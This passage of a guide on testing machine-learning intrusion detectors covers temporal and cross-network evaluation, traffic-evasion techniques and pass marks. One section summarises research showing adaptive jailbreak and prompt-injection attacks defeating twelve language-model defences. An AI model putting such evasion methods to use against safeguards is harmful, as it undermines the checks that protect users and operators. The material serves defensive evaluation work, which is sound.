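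Choosing the threshold on the final test data also gives a detector information it would not have in use. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns of this for detectors that analyse records of activity inside a computer. Some methods need the full set of test scores, or assume that attacks are present among them, but a live system must decide on each connection before later scores are available.

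### Testing in time order

The best-known rules for time-ordered testing come from research on Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three constraints:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, the benign and malicious items must come from the same dates. If they don't, a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones and appear to detect malware.
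3. The share of malicious items in the test must be close to the share in real use.

They applied these rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With random splits, two well-known detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The second detector had scored 0.97 in a random split where 90% of the apps were malicious, so mixing the dates and using an unrealistic share of malicious apps had together roughly tripled its score.

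A later version by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps over five years, and scores fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and from 0.84 to 0.36. A deep-learning detector had held up best over time in the earlier study, but it did worse than a simpler model on the longer dataset. Both studies are now dated and neither used network traffic, so a traffic detector's scores may not fall by the same amount. The smaller gaps in the recent traffic studies are probably a better guide for a detector that reads flows.

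To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and his co-authors defined the Area Under Time (AUT). If f(x_k) is a score such as F1 in test period k, and there are N periods, then:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

A detector that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months would have an AUT of (0.85 + 0.65 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.65. AUT is a fair way to compare two products but would be a poor pass mark for a gate, because the detector would still have authority in the fourth month, when it scores only 0.4. A company should set its limit for the worst period in the test. The test should also extend as far beyond the training data as the authority will last, because a four-week test provides no direct evidence about the last two months of a 90-day authority.

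Information can still leak between the training and test data when the data are in chronological order. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists several such leaks. For instance, a feature that summarises the last ten minutes may draw on both training and test data, or testers may scale the features using averages from the whole dataset.

### Testing on another network

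Time-ordered results from one network may still be a poor guide to a detector's performance on another. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a random forest on UNSW-NB15 and on TON IoT, a dataset that includes household and industrial devices. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the model was 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% accurate on TON IoT. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, accuracy fell below 40% in both directions.

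Other studies have found similar drops in performance. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which four classifiers fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance level on other versions of an enterprise dataset. In a comparison of three industrial datasets, the average F1 score across classes fell by up to 30 percentage points.

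A detector can still catch some attacks in traffic from a source it was not trained on. *NIDS Neural Networks Using Sliding Time Window Data Processing with Trainable Activations* (2024) tested models on a separate dataset that the researchers had recorded themselves, and in some cases the models caught more than 99% of port scans, which look much the same on any network. Other test results varied drastically from one training run to the next, even though the training accuracy had become more stable. A company should therefore test the exact trained model it will use, since another model trained from the same design may behave differently.

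A company that installs a vendor's pre-trained detector is, like the researchers who switched datasets, using it on traffic from a network it wasn't trained on. The vendor's score on its own data therefore can't replace a local test. These experiments don't show that a detector trained and tested on the same network will fail there, and part of the drop in performance may come from different attacks or different ways of calculating features.

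### What the test set for a gate should contain

The company in the running example could record six months of its own traffic with the same sensors and feature software that the live detector will use. It could train on the first two months, choose the threshold on the third and test on the last three, so that the test covers about the same length of time as the detector's 90-day authority to act. Those three months would include roughly 900 million flows, far more than the 31 million required for the strictest pass mark.

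The company also has to plan for rare legitimate events, because several of them look like attacks:

| Legitimate event | What it can look like | How to include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month-end backup or payroll run | Bulk theft of data | Cover at least three month-ends |
| Patch day | Malware spreading to many machines | Cover several release dates, including an urgent one |
| Authorised security scan | An attacker looking for a way in | Run scans during the test and record their source |
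| Server migration | A compromised machine contacting new hosts | Add a recorded migration or rehearse one |

Three backups are still a tiny sample. Even if the detector blocks none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of backups it would block is 63%. The company could rehearse more backups, or write a response rule that requires approval before blocking the backup server. The rule takes less work, but an attacker who takes over that server would benefit from the exemption.

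Authorised testers should run the attacks on the same network, against machines set aside for the purpose. Ordinary traffic has to continue during the attacks, or the company will repeat the mistake in the Mirai recording. Engelen's team recommends using several tools and settings for each type of attack. The testers should also check that each attack worked and label failed attempts separately. To keep the model from learning shortcuts, they can launch attacks from several parts of the network, send benign traffic from the same machines, and remove addresses and timestamps from the model's inputs. Keeping some attack tools out of the training data would show whether the detector can recognise attacks from tools it was not trained on. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar precaution, the disjoint split, which can keep the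 machines used in training out of the test.

The third TESSERACT constraint seems hard to meet when only one flow in 100,000 is malicious, but the company can measure the false-positive rate on recorded traffic and recall on staged attacks, and use Bayes' theorem to calculate precision at the live base rate. This works because changing the proportions in a test changes precision but leaves recall about the same, as Pendlebury's team found when they removed benign apps. The method doesn't work if a detector's score for one flow depends on the traffic around it, such as the number of connections in the past minute. In that case, the testers have to place the attacks inside normal traffic at a realistic volume.

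### When local data are scarce or private

Representative test data are hard to obtain because few organisations have labelled attacks from their own network, and months of recorded traffic reveal a lot about the people who use it. Arp and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes cannot deploy a detector on a live network for privacy or ethical reasons, and that some unrepresentative data are unavoidable.

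Privacy is mainly an argument against publishing the data. A company that already monitors its traffic can test a detector internally without giving the recording to anyone, and it can ask the vendor to install the model where the data are stored. Storing the data is still a privacy risk, because flow records show who contacted whom even without the content, and a six-month archive is worth stealing. The company can limit access, replace addresses with codes and delete the records after the test. Running the detector in shadow mode can also reduce how much data the company needs to store.

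Missing labels matter less for benign traffic, since analysts need to check only the flows that the detector flags. Some undiscovered attacks will remain in the recording, so the company can't use it to measure recall. An anomaly detector trained on the recording may also learn these attacks as normal behaviour.

A small company might collect only ten independent attacks, and catching all ten would support a recall of just 74% or more. It could import attack traffic from elsewhere. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* describes XeNIDS, a framework that tests detectors across several datasets and can widen the range of attacks they detect without extra labelling. However, Arp's team warns that mixing incompatible sources often creates new shortcuts. One way to check is to train a simple model to distinguish the imported benign traffic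 from the local benign traffic. If it succeeds easily, the imported attacks probably contain the same telltale differences.

How much this scarcity matters depends on the authority the company wants to grant. The main danger of a one-hour block is cutting off legitimate users, and a company has plenty of benign traffic with which to measure that risk. If recall is lower than hoped, analysts can still catch some of the attacks the detector misses. The scarcity matters more when an agent closes alerts unsupervised, because ten staged attacks provide very little evidence of how often it would dismiss a real attack. A company with so few examples should keep a person reviewing the alerts the agent wants to close.

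## What an evading attacker can change in real traffic

A detector that catches 95% of staged attacks may catch far fewer when attackers try to evade it. Evasion means changing malicious activity so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

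Evasion lowers the precision of automatic blocks as well as the recall. In the running example, the original detector makes about 10,000 wrong blocks a day and 95 correct ones. If attackers learn to get 60 of every 100 malicious flows past it, it still makes about 10,000 wrong blocks a day but only 40 correct ones, so precision drops from 0.9% to 0.4%.

Average recall can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose there are ten ways to run the same port scan, and a detector catches nine of them every time and the tenth half the time. Its average recall is 95%, but its recall is only 50% against an attacker who has found the tenth way.

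### Changing the numbers or changing the traffic

Researchers test evasion in two ways. A feature-space attack edits the numbers that the model takes as input. A traffic-space attack, often called a "problem-space" attack in the research literature, changes the packets or the behaviour that produces them, and the usual software then recalculates the features. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of increasing a flow's duration, which a researcher can do in feature space by typing a larger number, while in traffic space someone has to alter the malware so that it pauses between messages.

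Let z be the original traffic, φ the software that turns traffic into features, f the model's score and t the threshold for flagging. A feature-space attack looks for a small change δ such that:

f(φ(z) + δ) < t

A traffic-space attack looks for a transformation T such that:

f(φ(T(z))) < t, where T(z) still carries out the attack

Some transformations of the traffic leave the features exactly as they were, and many changes to the features correspond to no possible traffic.

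Most feature-space experiments use one of two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out which direction of change in each feature would most increase the model's error, and moves every feature a distance ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps but keeps each feature within ε of its starting value. Both methods need the model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to small changes in the input. An attacker without them can train a substitute model and use its gradients to alter flows, which may also fool the real detector.

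Espindola, Santin and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how often such attacks produce impossible flows. They trained a small neural network on UNSW-NB15 and altered 4,788 denial-of-service flows that it had detected, moving each feature by up to a tenth of its range. They then checked every altered flow against relationships that hold in real flow records, such as the average packet length lying between the shortest and the longest.

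| Features altered | Method | Flows that evaded detection | Share of those that broke a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 (61%) | 2% |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 (60%) | 56% |
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 (72%) | 99% |
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 (81%) | over 99.9% |
| Both | FGSM | 2,910 (61%) | 99% |
| Both | PGD | 3,871 (81%) | over 99% |

Almost every successful attack on the volume features therefore produced a record that contradicted itself. The timing attacks broke the rules less often, and only when the altered record contained timings for replies the server had never sent. When the team instead altered packets and recalculated the features, none of the resulting records broke a rule, but the team did not measure how many of them evaded the detector. The whole experiment used one model and one dataset. The team also checked only a short list of relationships, so passing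 the checks doesn't prove that an attacker could produce the flow.

### Conditions for a valid attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions in 2020 that an attack has to meet outside feature space. They wrote about machine learning in security generally, but the conditions apply easily to a flow:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change. Malware on a laptop can pad its packets or wait between them, but it can't rewrite the flow record that a sensor has already created.
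- **Preserved function.** The attack still has to work. Slowing a password-guessing attack to one guess an hour might hide it, but the attacker may then never find the password.
- **Plausibility.** The traffic should not look obviously artificial. Thousands of packets with identical padding might fool the model and still attract an analyst's attention.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change has to survive the software between the network and the model. If that software rounds durations to the nearest second, a delay of 50 milliseconds may make no difference to the score.

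Meeting all four is hard because one change to the traffic often alters several features. Suppose a flow carries 200,000 bytes in 200 packets over 20 seconds, a rate of 10,000 bytes a second. To cut the rate to 2,000 bytes a second without sending less data, the attacker has to stretch the flow to 100 seconds, which also raises the average gap between packets from about 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. The longer gaps may themselves look suspicious. A feature-space attack could lower the rate without changing the duration or byte count, which is impossible in a real flow.

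| Part of the flow | What an attacker can do | What limits the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of packets sent | Add padding, or divide the data differently | Padding raises the byte count, and packets have a maximum size |
| Timing of packets sent | Add delays | Delays slow the attack, and the network sets a minimum travel time |
| Number of connections | Spread the activity over more or fewer | Other features may count connections |
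| Protocol and port | Sometimes switch to another | The target has to accept it |
| Size and timing of replies | Influence them by changing the requests | The server decides what to send back |

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat the replies as out of reach because the receiving system determines them. That is largely true when the attacker is trying to break into someone else's server. It is not true when malware on the accounts department's laptop sends stolen files to a server that the attacker runs, since the attacker then controls both ends of the connection. A detector that relies on reply features may therefore resist evasion during a break-in and be easy to fool during the theft that follows.

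### Families of evasion

An evasion test that only adds padding will miss most of what attackers could try. It should cover several families:

- **Packet ambiguities.** In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham showed that a sensor and the machine it protects can interpret the same packets differently, for instance when fragments of a message overlap. The sensor may then reconstruct a harmless message while the machine receives a harmful one. Retraining the model won't fix this, because the error occurs before the model receives its input.
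- **Timing and size changes.** The attacker slows the activity down, pads it or divides it up.
- **Tunnelling.** The attacker carries one kind of traffic inside another, so the flow record describes only the outer connection.
- **Imitation.** The attacker copies the normal behaviour of the network, for example by sending stolen data at the hour and in the volume of the nightly backup.
- **Different commands.** The attacker pursues the same goal with another tool, or with other settings of the same tool.
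- **Black-box search.** The attacker varies the traffic, watches how the system reacts and keeps whatever gets through.

Changing commands is probably the least studied of these. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, call it a host-space perturbation and define it as any alternative set of operations that achieves the same goal from the same machines. For example, an attacker can easily choose a slower setting on a scanning tool. They reviewed 316 papers and found that earlier work had altered data already collected, such as a packet captured by a router or a finished flow record. An attacker who controls an ordinary laptop has no access to either. Even adding an exact number of bytes to a particular packet may be impractical, especially when the attacker's own software encrypts the traffic.

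### What the attacker knows and sees

How far any of these methods gets depends on the attacker. Research papers usually distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know nothing about its internals but may see its outputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues found these labels too coarse, and described attackers by five kinds of power:

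| Power | What it would allow | What is realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to training data | Building a similar detector, or poisoning this one | Usually none |
| Knowledge of the features | Choosing what to alter | Partial, by guessing from common practice |
| Knowledge of the trained model | Calculating gradients directly | Usually none |
| Feedback on the detector's decisions | Searching by trial and error | None or very little |
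| Depth of manipulation | Altering traffic, or the features themselves | Traffic only |

Their most realistic attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the detector's features, no access to its training data and no feedback from it. They argue that someone of average skill could do this with few resources. At the other extreme, an attacker who could edit features directly would need to control part of the detector, and could then switch it off instead.

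The estimate of how much feedback an attacker gets needs to be higher for a detector that can block traffic. A detector that only raises alerts sends them to a console that the attacker can't see. Apruzzese and colleagues list three exceptions: the attacker gains access to that console or its logs, buys the same commercial product and tests against it privately, or faces a system that automatically stops the traffic it detects. In the last case the attacker can see which connections get through, so a detector that held up well while it only raised alerts may be easier to evade once it can block.

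Blocking also slows the attacker's search for traffic that evades the detector. If each failed attempt gets an outside address blocked for an hour, an attacker can fail at most 24 times a day with one address and 2,400 times with 100. The published attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed assumed anything from tens of attempts to an unlimited number, so a limit like this would stop only some of them. The failures may alert the defenders. The attacker also has to work out whether the detector caused a failure, since connections fail for many other reasons.

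An attacker can avoid these limits by buying the product. This is expensive, and the attacker would also have to find out which product the company uses and imitate the company's network, but could then make unlimited attempts. Companies that buy their detector should therefore assume a better-informed attacker than companies that build their own, at least if they have reason to fear a well-funded group.

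### Evasion experiments in feature space

The largest recent drops in accuracy come from attacks in feature space. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows from a network of smart devices. The random forest was 99.98% accurate on unaltered flows, but only 26.8% accurate after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.01, a hundredth of a standard deviation in each feature. The same attack lowered the accuracy of a neural network described as a CNN only from 99.1% to 95.5%.

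Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so the random forest did about as well as a model that calls everything benign. That is a severe failure, at least in this test. Random forests have no gradients, so the researchers calculated the changes on the CNN and applied them to the random forest. The attack therefore didn't need access to the random forest's internals.

However, the experiment produced no valid traffic. Raj and colleagues accept that FGSM and PGD "will still result in broken network packet samples". The model's 30 features included each flow's time and identifier, and the researchers split the data at random. If the forest had learned shortcuts from those features, as detectors in the previous section had, a tiny change to them could explain some of the collapse. Raj and colleagues recommend CNNs for live use in hostile conditions, which goes further than this evidence allows.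 PGD with ε = 0.1 brought all three models below 30%.

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight methods to alter malicious flows until they fooled one neural network, then tried the altered flows on 15 detectors, including that network. All the detectors had learned from the same collection of flow records. Average recall fell from 87% on unaltered attacks to 67% on a mixture of altered and unaltered ones. The three most effective methods, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, had median success rates of 82% to 88%.

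These attacks did not produce valid traffic either, and Alatawi describes the work as an analysis of features rather than packets. The average success rate against undefended models is 41% in the paper's abstract but 56% in the main text, and the recall figures fit 56%.

Alatawi's results suggest that some tree-based models are less brittle than others. Recall fell from 97% to 65% for the random forest, but only from 98% to 87% for LightGBM, which also combines decision trees. Combining detectors did not reliably help. A majority vote of nine models still let through 60% of the altered flows, because the models shared many of the same weaknesses. Requiring two detectors to agree before the system blocks, as considered earlier, could be worse still, since the attacker needs to fool only one of them.

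The best defence in the study, an ensemble of LightGBM models trained on altered flows, cut the attacks' average success rate to 3%. But the test used the same eight alteration methods as the training, so it shows only that the ensemble recognises alterations made by those methods, and an attacker who knew about the defence would try others.

Filtering out impossible flows weakens these attacks but doesn't eliminate them. In *Classify Me Correctly if You Can*, Rusch, Jodeiri Akbarfam and colleagues (2024) built a packet validator, which checks whether an altered record obeys the rules of its network protocol, such as not belonging to two transport protocols at once. They ran two black-box attacks, which need only the model's outputs, against decision trees and neural networks with and without defences. The tests covered two datasets and 48 attack configurations, with a limit on how many rounds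 each attack could run. They concluded that black-box evasion remains a threat to these detectors despite the protocol constraints.

This is stronger evidence than an unchecked feature-space attack, but it is still not a traffic-space result, because the validator examined records after the attack had altered them. A record can obey every protocol rule and still describe traffic that no longer does any harm, such as a flood too slow to overload anything.

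### Evasion experiments with altered traffic

Attacks on packets have also succeeded. In 2020, Han and colleagues reported evasion rates above 97% in half of their cases against Kitsune, the neural-network detector that a simple packet count outperformed in the previous section. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that evasion does not require editing features directly. They altered recorded packets, for example by adding bytes to their contents, which changed the features. Verkerken and colleagues object that an attacker might not be able to make a machine send exactly those packets.

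Unguided changes to packets give less consistent results. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a 2024 experiment by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that added 1 to 100 random bytes to packets while keeping them valid. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector. The effect varied a lot between models, and some altered flows were easier to detect than the originals. An attacker who can't see the result would not know whether the change had made a flow harder or easier to detect.

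The clearest and simplest demonstration in real traffic comes from Verkerken and colleagues, who started with a detector that caught every flow from a common password-guessing tool. When they ran the tool again with one setting changed from 1 to 0, the detector missed every flow, both in tests on benchmark datasets and on a real network. The traffic was valid because they produced it by running the tool, and they didn't need to calculate a gradient or know which features the model used.

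The detector had learned what one command looks like and failed to recognise another, which is a familiar weakness of narrow training data, so one could argue that this isn't evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022, writing that using an entirely new malware variant would defeat the purpose of an adversarial attack, because such attacks rely on small modifications. The distinction is useful to researchers who want to know why a model failed, but it makes little difference to a company deciding whether to let the detector block traffic, because the password guessing continues either way.

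The experiment also reveals a gap in feature-space testing. Withstanding white-box attacks can guarantee that a model withstands weaker black-box ones only if the changes are the same size, which limits Raj and colleagues' argument that the first necessarily implies the second. FGSM and PGD keep every feature within ε of its original value, but a real attacker has no such limit. Verkerken and colleagues found that changing one character in a command had drastic effects on the features. A feature-space test can therefore miss easy attacks that change the features by a large amount, and it can also exaggerate the danger by including impossible flows.

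### Are these attacks practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy make the most detailed case that evasion remains impractical. They reviewed attacks published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attacker would need for each route to succeed. They don't claim that evasion is harmless. Their argument is that most published attacks assume access that real attackers lack, and that defending against those attacks can waste money.

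They start from the premise that outsiders can't reach the model's input, so a practical attack has to work through traffic. This premise is hard to dispute, and Apruzzese and colleagues share it. It rules out the attacks in the Raj and Alatawi experiments as direct threats, though an attacker might still reach the same weaknesses another way.

They also assume that an attacker must know which features the detector uses and how it prepares them to know what to change. Apruzzese and colleagues think an expert could guess some of the features, because most network detectors measure similar things. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that a company can choose features that are hard to alter. Such features would help against padding and delays, but the password-guessing experiment did not require any guesses about features.

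They also argue that attackers can't query an intrusion detector, and so can't learn by trial and error. An attacker who did control the detector's inputs and outputs, they say, wouldn't need elaborate mathematics. The premise that attackers can't query the detector is sound if it sends alerts to a console, but much weaker if it blocks traffic, and blocking detectors are the kind that most need testing before they are allowed to act.

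Altering attack traffic doesn't necessarily break the packets or ruin the attack. Delaying packets leaves the payload alone, and changing an attack tool's own settings normally produces traffic that the target accepts. Other changes are riskier. A packet with a false length in its header gets thrown away, and a changed payload may no longer exploit the flaw it was aimed at. Many studies never check whether the altered attack still works, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out.

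Their last premise concerns retraining. Many detectors regularly learn from new data, so the model may have changed by the day after an attack is prepared. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three models on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, retrained them daily and attacked them using gradients that were current, one day old or two days old. The table shows the recall of two of the models under PGD.

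| Model | Before the attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |

Retraining clearly helped, and the attacker in this test had unrealistically good access to the model and its features. However, the retrained neural network still missed 10% to 14% of the malicious flows. The third model, a CNN, kept a recall of 92% even against attacks computed from current gradients. Its precision fell from 99% to 55% because the researchers had also altered the benign flows, and the model flagged many of them as malicious. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came from these false alarms rather than from evasion.

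The experiment covers only three days of one flawed dataset, and the attacker never updates the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy expect that retraining would do little against blind changes, which don't use gradients. Daily retraining also complicates the gate because it replaces the model that passed the tests, and it may let attackers influence what the new model learns.

elShehaby and Matrawy identify three routes that might work: blind changes, inferring the detector's behaviour from side effects such as response times, and training a substitute model on similar data. Each has problems. Side effects vary with network load, and watching them for long enough raises the risk of discovery. The main example of a substitute model, a botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues in 2023, assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

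Their argument is persuasive about gradient-based attacks but much less so about evasion in general. They cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, which reached a similar view after discussions between academics and industry specialists. The paper could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, and it argued that attackers have simpler methods that work. That is a reason to worry less about FGSM and more about someone changing a setting and trying again.

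### Which attacks to test first

If elShehaby and Matrawy are right, a company should spend little on defences against white-box attacks until it has tested its detector against easy changes that need no knowledge of the model. The traffic-space results support the same starting point for a different reason, since an easy change has already defeated a detector completely. The disagreement is mostly about what should come next, and the answer depends on what authority the company plans to give the detector.

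For the running example, the testers could start by rerunning each staged attack with different tools and settings, then add delays, padding and tunnelling. They should run the commands again instead of editing old recordings, because Verkerken and colleagues found that edited data can misrepresent what a changed command produces. If the detector misses these variants, the company doesn't need a more sophisticated test to conclude that the detector isn't ready to block traffic.

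If the detector passes, testers would then run a black-box search for traffic that evades it, seeing what gets blocked as a real attacker could. This search matters less for a detector that only escalates cases to an analyst, because the attacker gets slower and less reliable feedback. If the company uses a commercial product and expects well-funded attackers, it should also let the testers practise on a private copy first.

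Testers can run white-box attacks in feature space last, or alongside the other attacks as a low-effort way to look for weak points. If one succeeds, they should try to reproduce it in traffic, and should not fail the detector on the feature-space result alone. The traffic tests are still necessary even if every feature-space attack fails.

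## Running an evasion test and setting its pass mark

One successful attack can show that a detector is easy to evade. Even if every attack in the test fails, the detector may still be easy to evade, because a real attacker may try something the testers didn't think of. Testers therefore have to try as hard as they can to evade the detector, and they have to base the pass mark on what an attacker could do after evading it once.

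### The order of the test

The testers first freeze the system. The trained model, the feature software, the threshold and the response rule must all be the ones the company will use. They then work through six steps:

1. Fix the attacker model, meaning what the attacker knows, sees and can change. In the running example, this might be someone who controls one office laptop, hasn't seen the detector, and can tell when the system blocks a connection.
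2. Choose attacks that succeed on the network when the detector is off.
3. Confirm that every altered version of those attacks still succeeds.
4. Turn the detector on and run known evasions, such as delays, padding and different tools.
5. Give the testers a fixed amount of time and a fixed number of attempts to adapt their attacks to this detector.
6. Record every attack that gets through, and note the slowest and the loudest.

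Running the attacks with the detector off shows which ones another control blocks, so the testers don't credit the detector with stopping them. For example, if a test server locks accounts after five wrong passwords, password guessing fails whether or not the detector notices it. The testers should turn off the lockout on a spare server, give one account a weak password, and check that the guessing tool finds that password.

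Testers also need to check that the altered attacks still work, because it would be unfair to fail a detector for missing an attack that doesn't. The best evidence that an attack worked is on the target machine, such as being able to log in with the guessed password.

Testers try known evasions before adaptive attacks because known evasions take little effort and are easy to repeat on the next version of the detector. If few of them succeed, the testers might get ten days and 100 outside addresses for an adaptive attack, in which they revise their approach after each failure. If each failure blocks an address for an hour, they can make at most 24,000 failed attempts. The company should set the number of days and addresses beforehand, so that nobody can end the search early because the results look good.

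The slowest successful evasion shows how patient an attacker would have to be. If the only way to steal 20 gigabytes unnoticed takes three months, the detector has still made the theft much harder. The successful evasion with the most traffic or connections shows how much an attacker can do before the detector reacts. If the testers can copy the same 20 gigabytes undetected in one night, the detector offers little protection against theft.

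### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A test that runs only known evasions may miss the ones attackers use, because developers can tune a detector to a published list and attackers can choose their method after the developers have finished. Such a test would take less work, though, and its results would be easier to compare between products.

Researchers learned how to test for evasion by studying image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after tiny changes to it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues urged researchers to test each defence with attacks designed against it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used such attacks to break defences that had looked strong in their developers' own tests.

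Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The team ran automated attacks in rounds, measuring how well each round did and using the results to improve the next. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

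Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add markers or reminders to the model's input let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search raised the success rate to over 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

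On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A company should therefore include at least one skilled person in the adaptive stage, but it shouldn't expect one tester to match hundreds of contestants.

### What carries over to traffic

This evidence comes entirely from language models, so its success rates are not estimates for traffic detectors. The closest comparison is four filters that label text as safe or unsafe before it reaches the model. The adaptive search evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. However, the search had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Someone attacking a company usually learns at most whether a connection got through.

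Text is also easier to change than traffic. An attacker can reword a message thousands of times, but altered traffic still has to reach its target and do its job, and the attacker may lose an address with each failure. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken rather than how hard it was to break. Their results therefore don't measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

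The reason fixed tests mislead does apply to traffic detectors. They too can learn to recognise the attacks on a list without learning to recognise the behaviour behind them, as Verkerken and colleagues showed in their password-guessing experiment.

Secrecy may also offer less protection than a company hopes. MELON, one of the 12 defences, relies on a hidden prompt. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% with full details. A company that keeps its detector's features secret should still test what happens if an attacker learns them.

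If the adaptive search finds no evasions, testers can't use the rule of three to set an upper bound on the evasion rate, because their attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will try. The result shows only that people with these skills and this budget did not find a way to evade the detector.

### One success in 300 variants

Suppose the testers run 300 working variants, 50 from each of six families, and the detector misses one, which sends stolen files at the same hour and in the same volume as the nightly backup. The average evasion rate is 0.3%, which looks excellent.

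The testers should run the successful variant again, for example 20 more times, before drawing any conclusion. If it gets through only once, the first success was partly luck. If it gets through every time, they can be 95% confident that it works at least 86% of the time.

If one of the 300 variants works reliably, an attacker who finds it would stop searching and keep using it. The average of 0.3% applies only to an attacker who picks a variant at random each time and never learns from the result. Finding the working variant by trying them in random order would take about 150 attempts on average. If every failure blocks an outside address for an hour, the search would take about six days with one address. With 100 addresses, the attacker could try all 300 variants in little more than two hours. After that, nearly every theft would succeed until the company changed the detector, and the attacker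 could sell the variant to others.

The average also depends on how many variants the testers wrote. Adding 2,700 variants that the detector easily catches would lower the evasion rate to 0.03% without making the network safer.

### Choosing the pass mark

A company could base its pass mark on any of four things. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Basis for the pass mark | Example limit | Result in this case | Main weakness |
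| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average evasion rate | At most 1% of variants get through | Pass, at 0.3% | Easy variants hide a reliable one |
| Worst family | At most 5% of any family gets through | Pass, at 1 in 50 or 2% | A large family can hide a reliable variant too |
| Cost to the attacker | No reliable variant reaches its goal within 24 hours | Fail, because the theft takes one night | Costs can fall as tools improve |
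| Other controls | Another control stops every reliable variant in time | Depends on the other control | Both controls may have the same weakness |

When a whole evasion method works, a limit on the worst family is clearly better than a limit on the average. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) presents data from Picus, a vendor that simulates attacks on its customers' networks. Security controls blocked Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing credentials, 94% of the time when it read credentials from the usual part of a computer's memory. They blocked it only 17% of the time when it used other parts of memory, and 3% when it read the computer's registry, a database of settings. The average across all the simulated attacks was 69%, which doesn't show this gap. These are one vendor's figures and concern protection on individual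 computers, but the average in a network test could hide a weak method in the same way.

If the pass mark is based on the time and resources an attacker needs, those needed to use an evasion matter more than those needed to find it. The attacker has to search for the method only once, and anyone who buys it doesn't have to search at all. A delay that recurs with every use is more useful to the defender. A password-guessing variant that gets through only by making one guess an hour may be almost harmless, whereas the backup imitation steals everything in one night. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if ordinary computing hardware can break it in a day or so.

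A company can also accept a weakness if another control deals with it, such as a file server limit on how much one account can copy in a night. The testers should run the successful variant with that limit switched on to check that it works. A second detector that uses the same flow records offers much less protection, since the imitation may evade both. If the other control only alerts an analyst, the test should include the time the analyst takes to respond.

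The last two pass marks work best together. In the running example, the detector would fail if any reliable variant could reach its goal within 24 hours without another control stopping it. The company would still record the average and family rates to help compare successive versions of the detector.

A detector can pass this test even if some attacks evade it, because the pass mark depends on whether an evasion leads to serious damage. Adaptive attacks got past all 12 language-model defences, so a test that required a detector nobody can evade might be impossible to pass. A company can meet this pass mark by improving its other controls as well as the detector.

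The pass mark should be stricter the more existing checks the company would drop once the detector has authority. If analysts keep doing all their current work and the detector only adds automatic blocks, an attack that evades it leaves the company roughly where it was before. But if a triage agent can close alerts, the attack may never reach a person. The company should refuse the agent that authority if testing finds even one reliable way to get a serious attack dismissed.

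### Using the live threshold

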